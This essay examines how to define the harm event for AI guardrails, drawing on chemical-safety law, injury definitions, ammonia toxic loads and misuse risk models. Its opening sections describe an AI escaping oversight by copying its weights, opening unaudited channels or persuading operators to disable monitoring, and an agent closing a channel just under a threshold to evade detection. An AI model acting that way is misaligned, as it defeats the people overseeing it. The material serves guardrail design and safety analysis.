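The draft harm events that Bengio and colleagues gave in 2026 resemble Article 3 without Annex VI. One defines H as the event that the deployed system has taken actions that "meaningfully reduce" people's ability to inspect it, retrain it or shut it down. For example, the system might copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server, set up lasting communication channels outside the audited infrastructure, or persuade operators to turn off monitoring. Article 3 has the same structure, an adjective followed by "such as" and a few typical cases.

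A two-part version could keep the broad wording as the general duty and add criteria for deciding whether the event has happened. Under the invented criteria below, H is true if the system's actions lead to at least one of these:

- a copy of 5 percent or more of the weights reaches a computer that the developer does not control;
- a channel to an outside machine that is not on the audited list stays open for more than 24 hours;
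- monitoring stops for more than 2 hours, and the number of unmonitored copies × hours comes to at least 500;
- a shutdown order from an authorised person has not taken effect after 10 minutes;
- an inspection or retraining run starts more than 7 days late.

An auditor with access to the logs could settle most of these in an afternoon, while two auditors could argue for months about what "meaningfully" means. The predictor also has a clearer question to answer, and its answers can be checked once there are enough cases.

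The numerical version loses several things, and the most important is probably persuasion. If engineers come to trust the system so much that they stop reading its logs, they become much less able to notice a problem, but no numerical criterion applies because monitoring never stops. The original wording covers this case. A criterion for how many log entries people read would help a little, until staff started opening entries without looking at them.

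Copies × hours also fits AI worse than people × hours fits an evacuation. Adding up people's hours makes sense because an hour indoors is about as unpleasant for one neighbour as for another, but copies of an AI can be doing very different work. Under the criterion above, one copy could run unmonitored for 20 days (only 480 copy-hours), even if it had access to the weights.

Precise numbers are also easier to evade. Unlike a tank of ammonia, the system behind the guardrail may be an agent that plans, and if the limit were 24 hours, it could close the channel after 23. This difficulty led Bengio and colleagues to leave H open, and numerical criteria don't remove it. The EU also had decades of chemical accidents to learn from when it wrote its criteria. There is much less experience of AI systems escaping oversight, so the first set of numbers would mostly be guesses and would need frequent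 revision.

### Keeping the broad wording and refusing on any reading

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 guardrail would not require the designer to choose the numbers, because it uses the probability that an answer violates at least one plausible reading of the safety rule. In the 2026 version, the predictor's estimate includes uncertainty about the rule's meaning, so a dangerous reading raises the estimate by itself.

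Broad wording is attractive partly because nobody will write an equivalent of Annex VI for every subject people ask an AI about. It also covers harms nobody has thought of yet, and without an exact threshold, it is harder for an agent to stay just below the limit.

How it behaves depends on how the readings relate to each other. Suppose that the predictor finds three readings of "serious harm" in the contractor's case (the figures are invented):

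| Reading | How plausible the predictor finds it | Chance that the answer leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody dies | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Somebody spends a night in hospital, or worse | 40% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Somebody coughs for an hour, or worse | 10% | 1 in 20 |

Anyone whom ammonia kills or puts in hospital also meets the loosest description, so the readings are nested, and the chance of violating at least one is the chance of violating the loosest, 1 in 20. With a refusal limit of 1 in 100, the guardrail withholds the answer because of an interpretation that the predictor gives less than a 50% chance of being correct.

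Averaging gives 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 1 in 180. The guardrail would now release the answer, but more than nine-tenths of that figure still comes from coughing. The designer could instead tell the guardrail to ignore any reading less than 20 percent plausible, which removes the coughing and leaves 1 in 1,000. The result then depends on the 20 percent cutoff, so the designer has still had to choose a number. The cutoff is also harder to debate than "24 hours in hospital", because hardly anyone outside the development team could say what it means for the contractor.

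A defender could reply that a guardrail should be cautious while the meaning is in doubt, and that the doubt will shrink as the predictor learns. Bengio and colleagues made a version of this argument for theories about the world in 2024. Their guardrail multiplies each theory's plausibility by the probability of harm it predicts, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm estimate. They proved that, with enough data and under certain assumptions, the true probability of harm is no higher than this estimate. They reported that the guardrail becomes extremely conservative when it considers many theories.

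The proof needs a true theory that the data will eventually favour. Measurements can rule out some theories about how ammonia spreads, but data mostly can't favour one reading of "serious" over another. The predictor would learn from more accidents how often people cough and how often they die, but not which of these the designer meant by "serious". Evidence about how people use the word would narrow the range of readings somewhat, and the designer could narrow it much further by stating what they meant.

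Recent research on AI guardrails gives some support to precise wording. *No Attack Required* (2026) tested "skills", packages of instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a task, by running them repeatedly and checking whether agents broke the guardrails written into them. The guardrails that agents broke often contained terms such as "sensitive" or "critical action" without a working definition. However, of the 120 skills with violations, 46 had guardrails that an AI judge rated as well written throughout. The paper concludes that guardrails need to be testable in operation, which is a stronger requirement than reading well.

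In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), researchers turned some of the rules for AI agents into checks that ordinary code could enforce. Without the checks, agents broke those rules in 20 to 78 percent of task runs. With them, the code prevented the violations by construction, and the agents did their tasks no worse, though several of the measured improvements were not statistically significant. This is good evidence for criteria about what the AI itself does, such as sending weights to an unlisted computer, but weak evidence for the cold store, where H depends on whether a pipe leaks and no code can check that beforehand.

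Excessive refusal has had some formal study too. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model able to produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permissible outputs. Those could still be a small share of what people ask for, so the theorem does not show that cautious guardrails are useless. More practically, the paper argues that even a guardrail that stopped every unsafe output could create risk through what it excluded. A contractor who gets no answer may guess. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, but acknowledge that situations where withholding carries its own risk need separate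 analysis.

### Using both

EU law applies the broad clause before an accident, as a duty to prevent, and the numbers afterwards, to decide what a country reports. A guardrail also acts before the event, but it needs numbers at that stage. The broad clause works in chemical safety because people argue about it. An operator explains the precautions, an inspector objects, and the operator can appeal if the authorities ban the site from operating. A guardrail has seconds to decide and usually no one to argue with.

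It would be better to use both the numerical H and the broad clause, with different consequences. The guardrail would estimate the probability of the numerical H and the probability that the answer violates the broad clause. It would refuse when the first estimate crosses the refusal limit, and send the question to a person when only the second is high. The 2025 design already allows a guardrail to defer to humans in ambiguous cases. The reviewers' decisions would show where the numbers fall short, much as reports of near misses do for the Commission. Human review costs money and delays the answer, which a contractor may be waiting for in the machinery room, so it would suit a supplier of industrial advice better than a free chatbot with millions of users.

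For the cold store, the broad clause could be "serious danger to people from ammonia, immediate or delayed, inside or outside the building". The numerical H could be defined as true if, before the shut-off is back in service, at least a stated amount of ammonia escapes into the machinery room, ammonia kills somebody, or an ammonia injury keeps somebody in hospital for 24 hours. The amount should be based on the size of the room and how much ammonia a person can breathe before being seriously harmed. The EU's 24 hours in hospital is one of several tests of serious harm that safety regulators have used.

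## Deciding when a person counts as seriously harmed

The numerical H for the cold store counts an ammonia injury if it keeps somebody in hospital for 24 hours, a test from the EU's notification criteria. This is easy to check, but it could miss a contractor with burned lungs who refuses to stay or is sent home because the hospital is full. Aviation investigators, road statisticians and the UK's safety regulator use different evidence to decide when a person counts as seriously harmed.

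### The aviation criteria

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, gives the standard definition of a serious injury in Annex 13, its rules for investigating accidents. An injury is serious if it meets any one of six criteria, which the reference page *Serious Injury* reproduces.

| An injury is serious if it | Evidence that would settle it | What the criterion measures |
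|---|---|---|
| needs more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within seven days | Admission and discharge records | The care received |
| breaks a bone, apart from simple fractures of fingers, toes or nose | An X-ray | The injury |
| includes cuts that cause severe bleeding or damage a nerve, muscle or tendon | A surgeon's notes | The injury |
| affects any internal organ | A scan, an operation or a post-mortem | The injury |
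| includes second- or third-degree burns, or any burns on more than 5 percent of the body | The depth and area of the burn | The injury |
| involves verified exposure to infectious substances or harmful radiation | A laboratory test or a radiation badge | The exposure, even if the person never falls ill |

A broken wrist looks the same on an X-ray in any country, but time in hospital also depends on how many beds are free, how far away the patient lives and how cautious the doctor is. Even being admitted to hospital is a weak sign of severity. The British government's 2015 annual report, *Reported road casualties Great Britain*, examined English hospital admissions after road accidents between 1999 and 2011. On a six-point scale of severity, 69 percent scored only 1 or 2, and 12 percent scored 3 or more.

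The hospital criterion is still useful because it covers harm that nobody thought to list. A weakness of the injury criteria is that some have no minimum. Ammonia burns to the contractor's lungs would count as an organ injury without any hospital stay, but so might slight inflammation that clears up in a week. A coin-sized blister would also count, as a second-degree burn.

Versions of the definition also differ. The American rule, in eCFR's *§ 830.2 Definitions*, dates from 1988 and was last amended in 2022. It has the first five criteria but leaves out exposure, and it counts severe bleeding whether or not a cut caused it. ICAO's *ECCAIRS Aviation Data Definition Standard*, a list of codes for accident reports, requires the hospital stay to begin within 48 hours of the injury, while Annex 13 allows seven days. Someone who goes into hospital on the fourth day could therefore count as seriously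 injured under the annex but not under the codes. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets the threshold for serious burns at 10 percent of the body, double the aviation figure. A designer who borrows a definition should name the exact document and its date.

### Deaths within thirty days

ICAO's Annex 13 counts an injury as fatal if the person dies within thirty days of the accident. *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, from Malta's air accident bureau (BAAI), reproduces the rule with its opening words, "for statistical uniformity only". Countries need the same cutoff for their totals to be comparable, but the cutoff doesn't imply that a death on day 31 had some other cause.

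Other industries have set different time limits for counting a death. According to BTS's *Fatality Definition/Reporting by Mode* (2015), an American table of reporting rules, the limit was 30 days for air and road accidents but 24 hours for railways. A passenger who died on the third day would have been counted as a fatality after a plane crash but not after a train crash.

The time limit matters less for H than for a count of deaths. If H also covers serious injuries, a contractor who dies on day 40 will almost certainly have met an injury criterion already. A short limit does matter for harms that kill slowly without an early injury. For example, a 30-day limit would miss nearly every cancer that a radiation release caused.

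### From police judgement to hospital codes

European countries used to count serious road injuries mainly from police reports, each under its own definition. The European Transport Safety Council's *Reducing Serious Injuries on European Roads* (2025) lists the definitions of 32 countries. Germany counts people who spend at least 24 hours in hospital. Hungary includes injuries that usually take more than eight days to heal, while Malta counts anyone who hasn't regained their previous health within 30 days.

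Police officers often had to judge severity at the roadside, before anyone knew how long a victim would stay in hospital or take to recover. The International Transport Forum (2016) put their accuracy at about 60 percent. They also never heard about many injuries. ETSC cites a Dutch study in which the police recorded about 65 percent of the people seriously injured in collisions with a motor vehicle, but only about 12 percent of those seriously injured when no motor vehicle was involved, as when a cyclist falls.

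The resulting statistics were hard to use. Greece recorded one serious injury for every road death and Germany about 21. ETSC attributed the difference mainly to Germany's better reporting of non-fatal injuries. FERSI (2019), a forum of research institutes, concluded that accurate comparisons between countries were impossible, which made it hard to set an EU-wide target for reducing injuries.

In January 2013, officials from all the EU countries agreed to define a serious injury as one that puts a person in hospital as an in-patient and scores 3 or more on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The scale runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable), and someone with several injuries gets the score of the worst one. This is called the maximum score, or MAIS, so the threshold is known as MAIS3+. The rule is simple to apply, but a person with four injuries at level 2 falls below it.

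Countries can produce the figure in three ways, which Whitten (2025), in *Serious injury data*, describes for the European Commission:

- They can link each victim's police and hospital records. Whitten calls this ideal but notes that it raises problems under EU privacy law.
- They can use hospital records alone, as most do. Hospitals usually record diagnoses in the World Health Organization's coding system, so statisticians convert those codes into injury scores with a table.
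- They can multiply the police total by a correction factor from a sample of hospital records, which is a cheap way to get a first estimate.

Poland stopped work on MAIS3+ because its experts thought the conversion method gave incorrect results, and Estonia found the output of its own trial very doubtful.

The totals changed a great deal in some countries and hardly at all in others, as ETSC's figures for 2022 show.

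| Country | Serious injuries, national definition | Serious injuries, MAIS3+ |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 57,727 | 12,485 |
| Austria | 7,258 | 1,204 |
| Belgium | 3,413 | 3,386 |
| Portugal | 2,302 | 2,392 |

Most of the German difference probably comes from people who spent a night or two in hospital with moderate injuries. Portugal's national definition is 24 hours in hospital, and nearly everyone with a MAIS3+ injury should meet it, so the national total ought to be much larger. The most likely explanation is that the police missed many victims. Belgium's close match may also come from two offsetting errors, since Belgian police usually assign the severity without hearing back from the hospital.

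The EU has about 141,000 serious road injuries a year under national definitions and about 100,000 under the newer common definition, MAIS3+. The common definition has not made every country's figures comparable. *How does the Dutch number of road injuries compare to that elsewhere?*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, reports 13 MAIS3+ injuries per death in the Netherlands and 0.6 in Poland. SWOV attributes such gaps to incomplete reporting, different ways of assessing severity and, partly, different traffic. Whitten (2024), in *State of play with EU Member States and challenges to face*, was more positive, finding between three and seven MAIS3+ injuries per death in most countries with data, apart from a couple of outliers. Both findings can be right, because a common definition only helps where the underlying records are complete.

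An AI developer who defined H by hospital stays would run into the same problems. Suppose ammonia injures two contractors identically, but hospitals admit half of such patients in the first contractor's region and a quarter in the second's. An accurate predictor would give the first contractor twice the probability of H, so the guardrail might refuse the first and answer the second. A severity score would remove much of that difference. If the developer later changed the definition, a sudden fall in recorded harm might only reflect the change. The EU encourages countries to keep collecting figures under their old definitions alongside MAIS3+, and a developer could likewise keep recording harm under earlier versions of H.

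### The dangerous dose

A hospital can only score an injury after it has happened. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises on proposals to build near hazardous sites, where there may never have been an accident, so it starts from the amount of gas that people would breathe. HSE's *Assessment of the Dangerous Toxic Load (DTL) for Specified Level of Toxicity* describes an exposure with these effects:

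- almost everyone in the area suffers severe distress;
- a substantial fraction need medical attention;
- some people have serious injuries that need prolonged treatment;
- highly susceptible people might die.

An exposure at this level is a dangerous dose.

HSE bases its planning advice on broad harm criteria rather than the risk of death. It keeps the criteria broad because people respond differently to a gas, concentrations vary within a cloud, and the toxicity data are seldom good enough to predict exact effects. The same reasons count against relying on deaths. HSE adds that non-scientists can understand the criteria fairly easily. Counting only deaths would also record one casualty for an accident that killed one resident and put fifty into long-term treatment.

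The description is full of adjectives, but HSE turns it into a number called the toxic load:

*toxic load = cⁿ × t*

Here *c* is the concentration of the gas in parts per million (ppm), *t* is the time in minutes, and *n* depends on the gas. For methyl isocyanate, *n* is 1 and the dangerous dose is 750, which someone would reach after 5 minutes at 150 ppm or 30 minutes at 25 ppm. For ammonia, *n* is 2, so doubling the concentration quadruples the load. A short exposure to concentrated ammonia is therefore worse than a long exposure to dilute ammonia, even if the person breathes the same total amount.

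Most of the evidence comes from animals, because records of human accidents rarely include how much gas people breathed. HSE takes the exposure that kills about 1 percent of animals as its estimate of a dangerous dose. Researchers would need at least 100 animals to see one such death, but routine tests use groups of five or ten. Where data are scarce, HSE divides the concentration that kills half the animals by four. It generally uses the most sensitive species, and sets *n* at 1 if nothing better is available. HSE lists these weaknesses and says the approach is probably the best the data allow. Analysts who use the table will all get the same threshold, but the true threshold for people could be quite different.

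### The ammonia calculation

HSE's table gives ammonia a toxic load of 3.78 × 10⁸ ppm²·min for a dangerous dose and 1.03 × 10⁹ for a dose that would kill about half the people exposed to it. To find the concentration that produces either load, divide the load by the number of minutes and take the square root. For a dangerous dose over 30 minutes:

*√(378,000,000 ÷ 30) ≈ 3,550 ppm*

| Time in the gas | Dangerous dose | Dose that kills about half |
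|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8,700 ppm | 14,350 ppm |
| 30 minutes | 3,550 ppm | 5,860 ppm |
| 60 minutes | 2,510 ppm | 4,140 ppm |

For any given exposure time, the concentration that kills half the people exposed is only about 1.65 times the concentration that gives a dangerous dose, which kills very few. An assessor whose estimate of the gas level is off by that factor could mistake one dose for the other.

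These figures can replace "large" in the cold store's H. In a hypothetical machinery room of 200 cubic metres, 3,550 ppm is 0.71 cubic metres of ammonia gas. This weighs about half a kilogram, one twenty-thousandth of the EU's reporting threshold of 10 tonnes. If the contractor could get out within five minutes, a dangerous dose would take about 1.2 kilograms. Both weights assume that the gas spreads evenly and that no ventilation removes it. Somebody working beside the leak would breathe a much higher concentration than the room's average.

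Averaging the concentration over time also causes errors. Suppose the contractor spends 2 minutes in 8,000 ppm and then 28 minutes in 1,000 ppm. Adding up the load for each period gives 1.56 × 10⁸, or 41 percent of a dangerous dose. Using the average concentration over the half hour, about 1,470 ppm, gives only 17 percent. The predictor needs to model how the gas level changes as well as how much escapes.

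The right threshold depends on what people have to do while they are in the gas. A report for the NRC recommended a two-minute exposure limit of 300 ppm of ammonia for a reactor's control room, because the operators have to put on masks and keep running the reactor. The toxic load of that exposure is about 2,100 times smaller than a dangerous dose. A contractor who has to find and close a valve by hand is in a similar position, so a designer might want a lower threshold for that kind of repair.

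### Estimating a dose and checking an injury

A predictor can estimate a dose in advance from the size of the leak, the room, the ventilation and the time it takes to get out. Predicting an injury also requires predicting how one person's lungs would react. HSE can estimate how many people a toxic cloud would kill by counting everyone inside the line where half of those exposed would die, because survivors inside the line roughly balance deaths outside it. This method relies on people being evenly spread, so it doesn't work for one contractor.

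After the event, the injury is usually easier to check than the dose, because a hospital can examine the patient. An auditor would be unlikely to notice the loss of half a kilogram from a plant that holds three tonnes, so they would need the gas detector's readings, if the detector kept recording and could measure such a high concentration.

H could therefore use both. It would be true if, before the shut-off is back in service, at least one of these happens:

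- the detector's readings add up to a dangerous dose while somebody is in the room;
- ammonia causes an injury that a hospital scores at 3 or more;
- ammonia causes an injury that kills somebody within 30 days.

The severity score replaces the earlier criterion of 24 hours in hospital. Auditors can also check dose estimates and injury reports against each other. In its guidance on refuges for workers, HSE estimates that a similar dose would kill 1 to 5 percent of people and that half would need hospital treatment. If ten contractors, each at a different site, received that dose, the chance that none would need hospital treatment is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The real chance would be somewhat higher if healthy workers cope better than the general population. An auditor who found ten such cases and no patients should suspect that the dose estimates were too high or that injuries were going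 unreported.

### Harms without an agreed scale

These methods cover physical injury far better than psychological injury. The European Commission describes the Abbreviated Injury Scale as anatomical, meaning that it classifies damage to parts of the body, so severe depression after a crash would have no score. Of the 32 national definitions that ETSC lists, only Poland's names mental illness, and the illness has to be permanent. Slovakia's includes "agonising suffering". The aviation criteria could cover a psychological injury only through the hospital-stay criterion, and only if investigators accepted it as an injury.

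The harm event for Bengio and colleagues' mental-health chatbot depends on psychiatric injury. Psychiatrists have questionnaires that rate symptoms, but the road and aviation definitions don't use them. Calculating a dose would be harder still, because a conversation has a duration but no concentration, and nobody in these industries has worked out how many hours of which replies would make a healthy person ill.

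Some of the road definitions use recovery time, which may be a workable substitute. Austria's includes a health problem or inability to work that lasts more than 24 days, and an auditor could apply a similar limit to depression as well as to a broken leg. This measure has some of the same faults as a hospital stay, since time off work depends on sick pay and the employer. People with depression may also never report it, and an auditor would still have to decide whether the chatbot had caused it.

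## Deciding which causes count, from accident to misuse

The cold store's H is true when ammonia hurts or endangers somebody, whether a seal failed, the contractor knocked a pipe, or somebody opened a valve on purpose. Regulators of aircraft, chemical sites and reactors have had to decide which causes to include in the events they count, and they have chosen differently.

### Aviation counts damage from any cause, but not every injury

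ICAO's Annex 13 counts a flight as an accident if somebody dies or is seriously injured from being in the aircraft, touching it or standing in its jet blast. It excludes injuries that are self-inflicted, inflicted by other people or due to natural causes. A passenger who has a heart attack or is stabbed by another passenger is therefore not an accident victim. Annex 13 investigations exist to prevent accidents, and an aircraft engineer can do little to prevent stabbings, which the police can deal with.

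These exclusions apply only to injuries, so serious damage to the aircraft counts as an accident whatever caused it. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French accident investigators examined the crash under Annex 13 and made recommendations on pilots' mental health and medical confidentiality. If the annex had covered only accidental damage, that work would have fallen to prosecutors, who investigate whether to charge someone.

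The American definition of an aviation accident does not exclude any causes, so statisticians separate them later. The US National Transportation Safety Board includes the four flights hijacked on September 11, 2001 in its totals of accidents and deaths but leaves them out when it calculates accident rates, so the rates still measure how often flights go wrong by accident.

### "Uncontrolled developments" in EU law

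Under the European Union's Seveso III directive, a major accident must result from "uncontrolled developments" at a site. On an ordinary reading, this excludes gas that an operator vents on purpose within its permit. The phrase doesn't refer to motive, so a release would seem to qualify if a saboteur opened a valve and took the plant out of the operator's control. Causes outside the site count too. Authorities must identify groups of sites where an accident at one could set off or worsen an accident at another, and the operators must share information about the danger.

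The directive draws firmer lines around activities. Article 2 exempts military sites, ionising radiation, transport, pipelines, mining, offshore oil and gas, and landfill. Lawmakers reasoned that other laws already covered these activities to an equivalent standard. The result can look arbitrary to a victim. An ammonia leak from a tanker unloading inside a large chemical plant can count as a major accident, but a leak from the same tanker on the road outside can't. A leak at a cold store with three tonnes of ammonia can't count either, because the directive doesn't cover a site that small.

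Exempting an activity is safe only if another law covers it. In January 2000 a dam holding waste from gold processing broke at Baia Mare in Romania, and water containing cyanide ran into rivers that feed the Danube. The 1996 directive had exempted mining. Lawmakers narrowed the exemption in 2003, and the current text covers waste dams in use that contain dangerous substances.

Removing a substance from the directive is harder. The European Commission must first assess whether the substance could in practice cause a major accident under normal or reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions. If not, the Commission may propose a change in the law. An AI developer could apply the same test before leaving a cause out of H, and show either that the cause can't produce the harm or that another safeguard deals with it.

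### Initiating events and sabotage at reactors

A nuclear PRA starts from a list of initiating events, disturbances that could lead to core damage if equipment or operators fail to respond. Typical entries are a broken coolant pipe, a loss of outside power, a fire and an earthquake. A cause missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated frequency of core damage.

Analysts do include carelessness. They estimate how often maintenance workers leave equipment in the wrong state and how often operators misread a situation. At Three Mile Island, someone had left the backup cooling water valves closed. The contractor's disconnected shut-off is the same kind of fault, and a PRA of the cold store would include its probability.

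Risk assessments normally leave sabotage to a separate analysis. The NRC's 1986 policy statement kept it out of the safety goals because the Commission saw no basis for measuring the risk. Secrecy is another reason, since a published list of the easiest ways to wreck a reactor would help saboteurs. Instead of measuring the risk, the NRC describes the attackers every plant must be able to defeat, including their weapons and any help from insiders. It tests each plant's guards with mock attacks at least every three years.

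A core damage frequency normally excludes sabotage, which readers can easily forget when a table gives the number without listing the causes it covers.

### Attackers who react to the defences

An AI that answers the public has to consider accidents and deliberate misuse together, because its users include both people who want to prevent a leak and people who want to cause one. PRA was designed for unintended failures, and risk analysts have argued for years about whether it works for deliberate attacks.

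In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism with a large event tree. Experts assigned probabilities to the terrorists' decisions, such as which target to attack. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council advised the department not to rely on the method until its faults had been corrected. One of the committee's main objections was that the tree treated an intelligent opponent's choices as chance events.

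Brown and Cox (2011) gave the fullest version of the objection in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. A pump fails at the same rate whether or not anyone has published its fault tree, but attackers look for information before choosing a target. If an analyst decides that the front gate is the most likely target and the owner puts guards there, the attacker will go round the back, so acting on the estimate makes it wrong even if it was right when it was made.

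Attackers may also know things that the defender doesn't. Suppose a defender believes that a site has a 10 percent chance of having a fatal weak point and a 50 percent chance of being attacked. Multiplying the two gives a 5 percent chance of a successful attack. But if the attacker inspects the site first, and strikes only if he finds the weak point, the chance is 10 percent. The defender judged the site correctly but got half the true figure, because the chance of an attack depends on whether it would work. Brown and Cox recommended choosing defences that hold up across the range of probabilities that attackers might act on.

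One reply is to take the attack as given. Security engineers often write the risk as:

*risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × damage*

Analysts then set the first term, the likelihood of an attack, to 1 and calculate the rest, which is roughly what the NRC does with its mock attacks. This avoids guessing an attacker's intentions but doesn't fully answer the objection, because an attacker will still pick the method most likely to succeed. The analyst therefore has to examine every method and use the worst result. That result can't be added to an accident frequency, since it measures how well the defences work and leaves out how often anyone will attack them.

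If designers assumed malice, their guardrail would treat every contractor as a saboteur. Much ordinary technical advice could help a saboteur at least a little, so a strict limit would block most of it.

The other common reply is to estimate the attackers' behaviour anyway, by asking experts about scenarios specific enough to dispute. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) had already argued in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* that no single method was likely to be enough for assessing terrorism risk, and that probabilistic methods had a place among several. The National Research Council's criticism still applies to any such estimate that treats the attackers' behaviour as fixed, but with a written scenario critics can at least see which number to dispute.

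### A model of AI misuse with numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, took this second approach to cyber attacks. Several of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risk. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. They chose nine.
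2. Divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage.
3. Estimate the factors for a world in which attackers get little or no help from AI.
4. Choose measures of AI ability. They used two sets of hacking tasks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to do tasks of a given difficulty.
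6. Combine the estimates by drawing random samples from them, which gives a range for the yearly loss.

One scenario concerns criminal groups of about ten people who extort money from medium-sized firms by stealing and locking their data. These are the estimates without AI:

| Factor | Most likely value | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups working this way | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
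| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Estimated separately for each step of the attack |
| Ransom, averaged over victims who pay and victims who refuse | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The last two rows come to about $0.8 million per successful attack, so the yearly loss is:

*10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million*

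This implies 128 successful attacks a year. The 6.4 percent is the product of the probabilities of each step, because the attacker has to get through every step, as with an AND gate in a fault tree. Each probability assumes that the previous step worked.

The first two rows cover the attackers' choices, where the evidence is thinnest. Murray and colleagues arrived at ten groups by starting with about 700 gangs that rent their software from its makers. They assumed that 200 of these were the right size, 40 percent of those went after firms of this kind, 40 percent of those used this form of extortion, and 29 percent of those broke in by this route. Varying the number of groups across its range changes the yearly loss from about $10 million to about $410 million. As a rough check, they calculated that all such criminals would earn $600 million at the same rate per person, reasonably close to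 the $813 million in ransoms that an outside firm had reported for 2024.

Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated AI's effect on this scenario. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also prompted a language model to answer as five different experts. In seven of the nine, the estimated loss was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

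They made some attempt to capture attackers who change targets. Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the victim, to test whether AI would lead the same attackers to take on larger and better-defended organisations. There was no clear sign of this for extortion. For attacks on infrastructure, the number of attackers going after large targets rose relative to the number going after small ones, but successful attacks grew less on large targets than on small ones.

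The model leaves out how defenders would respond, partly because the researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. It also leaves out guardrails, on the grounds that determined attackers can currently get round them. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the AI. Guardrail designers need that factor most, but it would be hard to estimate because a criminal refused by one system can try another.

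The approach is most convincing for crimes that happen often, since two thousand attempts a year leave traces in police files, company surveys and ransom payments. For an attack that has never happened, the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any effect of AI still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks need a different method. Someone who wants to gas a colleague in a cold store is much closer to an attack without precedent than to the extortion gangs.

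### Writing the cause into H, or leaving it out

The 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues leaves out deliberate misuse and queries crafted to trick the system. A guardrail in use will still receive questions from malicious people, and the wording of the harm event H determines whether the guardrail counts the harm they intend. Among the argument's sample harm events, the one about human oversight has to result from the system's own actions, while the one about the mental-health chatbot names no cause.

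For the cold store, one option is to keep H as it stands, so that it is true whenever ammonia gives somebody a dangerous dose or a serious injury, whatever the cause. The other is to limit H to certain causes, for example by adding "by accident".

Suppose the AI advises the contractor to carry a portable gas meter, but he leaves it in the van and is hurt. H is true under both wordings, because nobody meant the ammonia to escape. A narrower wording such as "although the contractor followed the advice" would exclude this case. The guardrail's estimates would then leave out one of the most likely ways for sound advice to end in an injury, and would be lower than the actual injury rate.

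The malicious contractor says in his question that he wants a colleague to breathe the gas. If the definition of H includes "by accident", the injury he plans isn't H, so the more clearly he explained his intent, the lower the predictor's estimate would be and the more likely he would be to get help. His explanation raises the estimate when H is defined by the outcome alone.

A definition that depends on motive is also hard to audit. In 1999 an EgyptAir airliner crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. American investigators concluded that a co-pilot's control inputs had caused the crash, but did not determine why he made them. Egypt's aviation authority blamed a mechanical fault. Everybody agreed that an aircraft had been destroyed, but if the event were defined as "an accidental crash", there would still be no agreement on whether it had happened.

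There is a reasonable case for naming causes, because narrow scenarios are easier to estimate accurately. Murray and colleagues kept narrowing theirs for this reason. But they also note that somebody deciding whether to release an AI would want to know the effect on total risk, and their nine scenarios don't add up to that. Total risk matters for a guardrail too, and there is less need to exclude irrelevant causes because the 2026 rule already excludes dangers that the answer doesn't add to.

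Leaving the cause out works less well with the particular way that the 2026 rule measures added harm. It uses the rise in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of H. These invented figures show what happens:

| Contractor | Probability of H if the AI withholds the answer | If it releases the answer | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but careless | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.69 |
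| Openly malicious | 20% | 30% | 0.54 |

The answer adds a thousand times more probability of harm when the contractor is malicious than when he is careless, but it raises the log-odds less because the malicious contractor was already dangerous. With a limit of 0.6 on the rise in log-odds, the guardrail would refuse the careless contractor and help the malicious one. The 2025 version of the rule, which compares the probability itself with a limit, would refuse the malicious contractor at any sensible setting. A designer could run both checks.

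Most malicious people won't state their intentions, so the predictor usually has to estimate from the wording how likely the asker is to mean harm. If one asker in 10,000 does, and the answer adds 10 percentage points to his chance of success, malice adds 1 in 100,000 to the probability of H. The honest askers' carelessness adds about 1 in 10,000, ten times as much. But once people learn that the guardrail refuses those who state their intentions, the malicious ones will copy the honest wording. If their share of the honestly worded questions rises tenfold, malice will add as much to the probability of H as carelessness does. This is Brown and Cox's objection on a small scale, and the predictor's estimate would be out of date until its training data reflected the change.

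A second estimate, which assumes that the asker is malicious, would help here because it doesn't depend on how many askers are malicious. It would probably be low for the question about the repair, because a saboteur would already have disconnected the shut-off and would gain little from being told that it may stay disconnected. It would be much higher for a question about hiding the disconnection from colleagues, which few honest contractors would need to ask. The designer could set a separate limit for this estimate, loose enough to let ordinary maintenance questions through.

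Auditors could still record whether each injury was accidental, deliberate or of unknown cause, without making the cause part of H. They could then calculate a separate rate for each, as American aviation statisticians do. A rise in deliberate injuries would be a sign that attackers had found wording the guardrail accepts.

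## Grading severity and setting a tolerable probability

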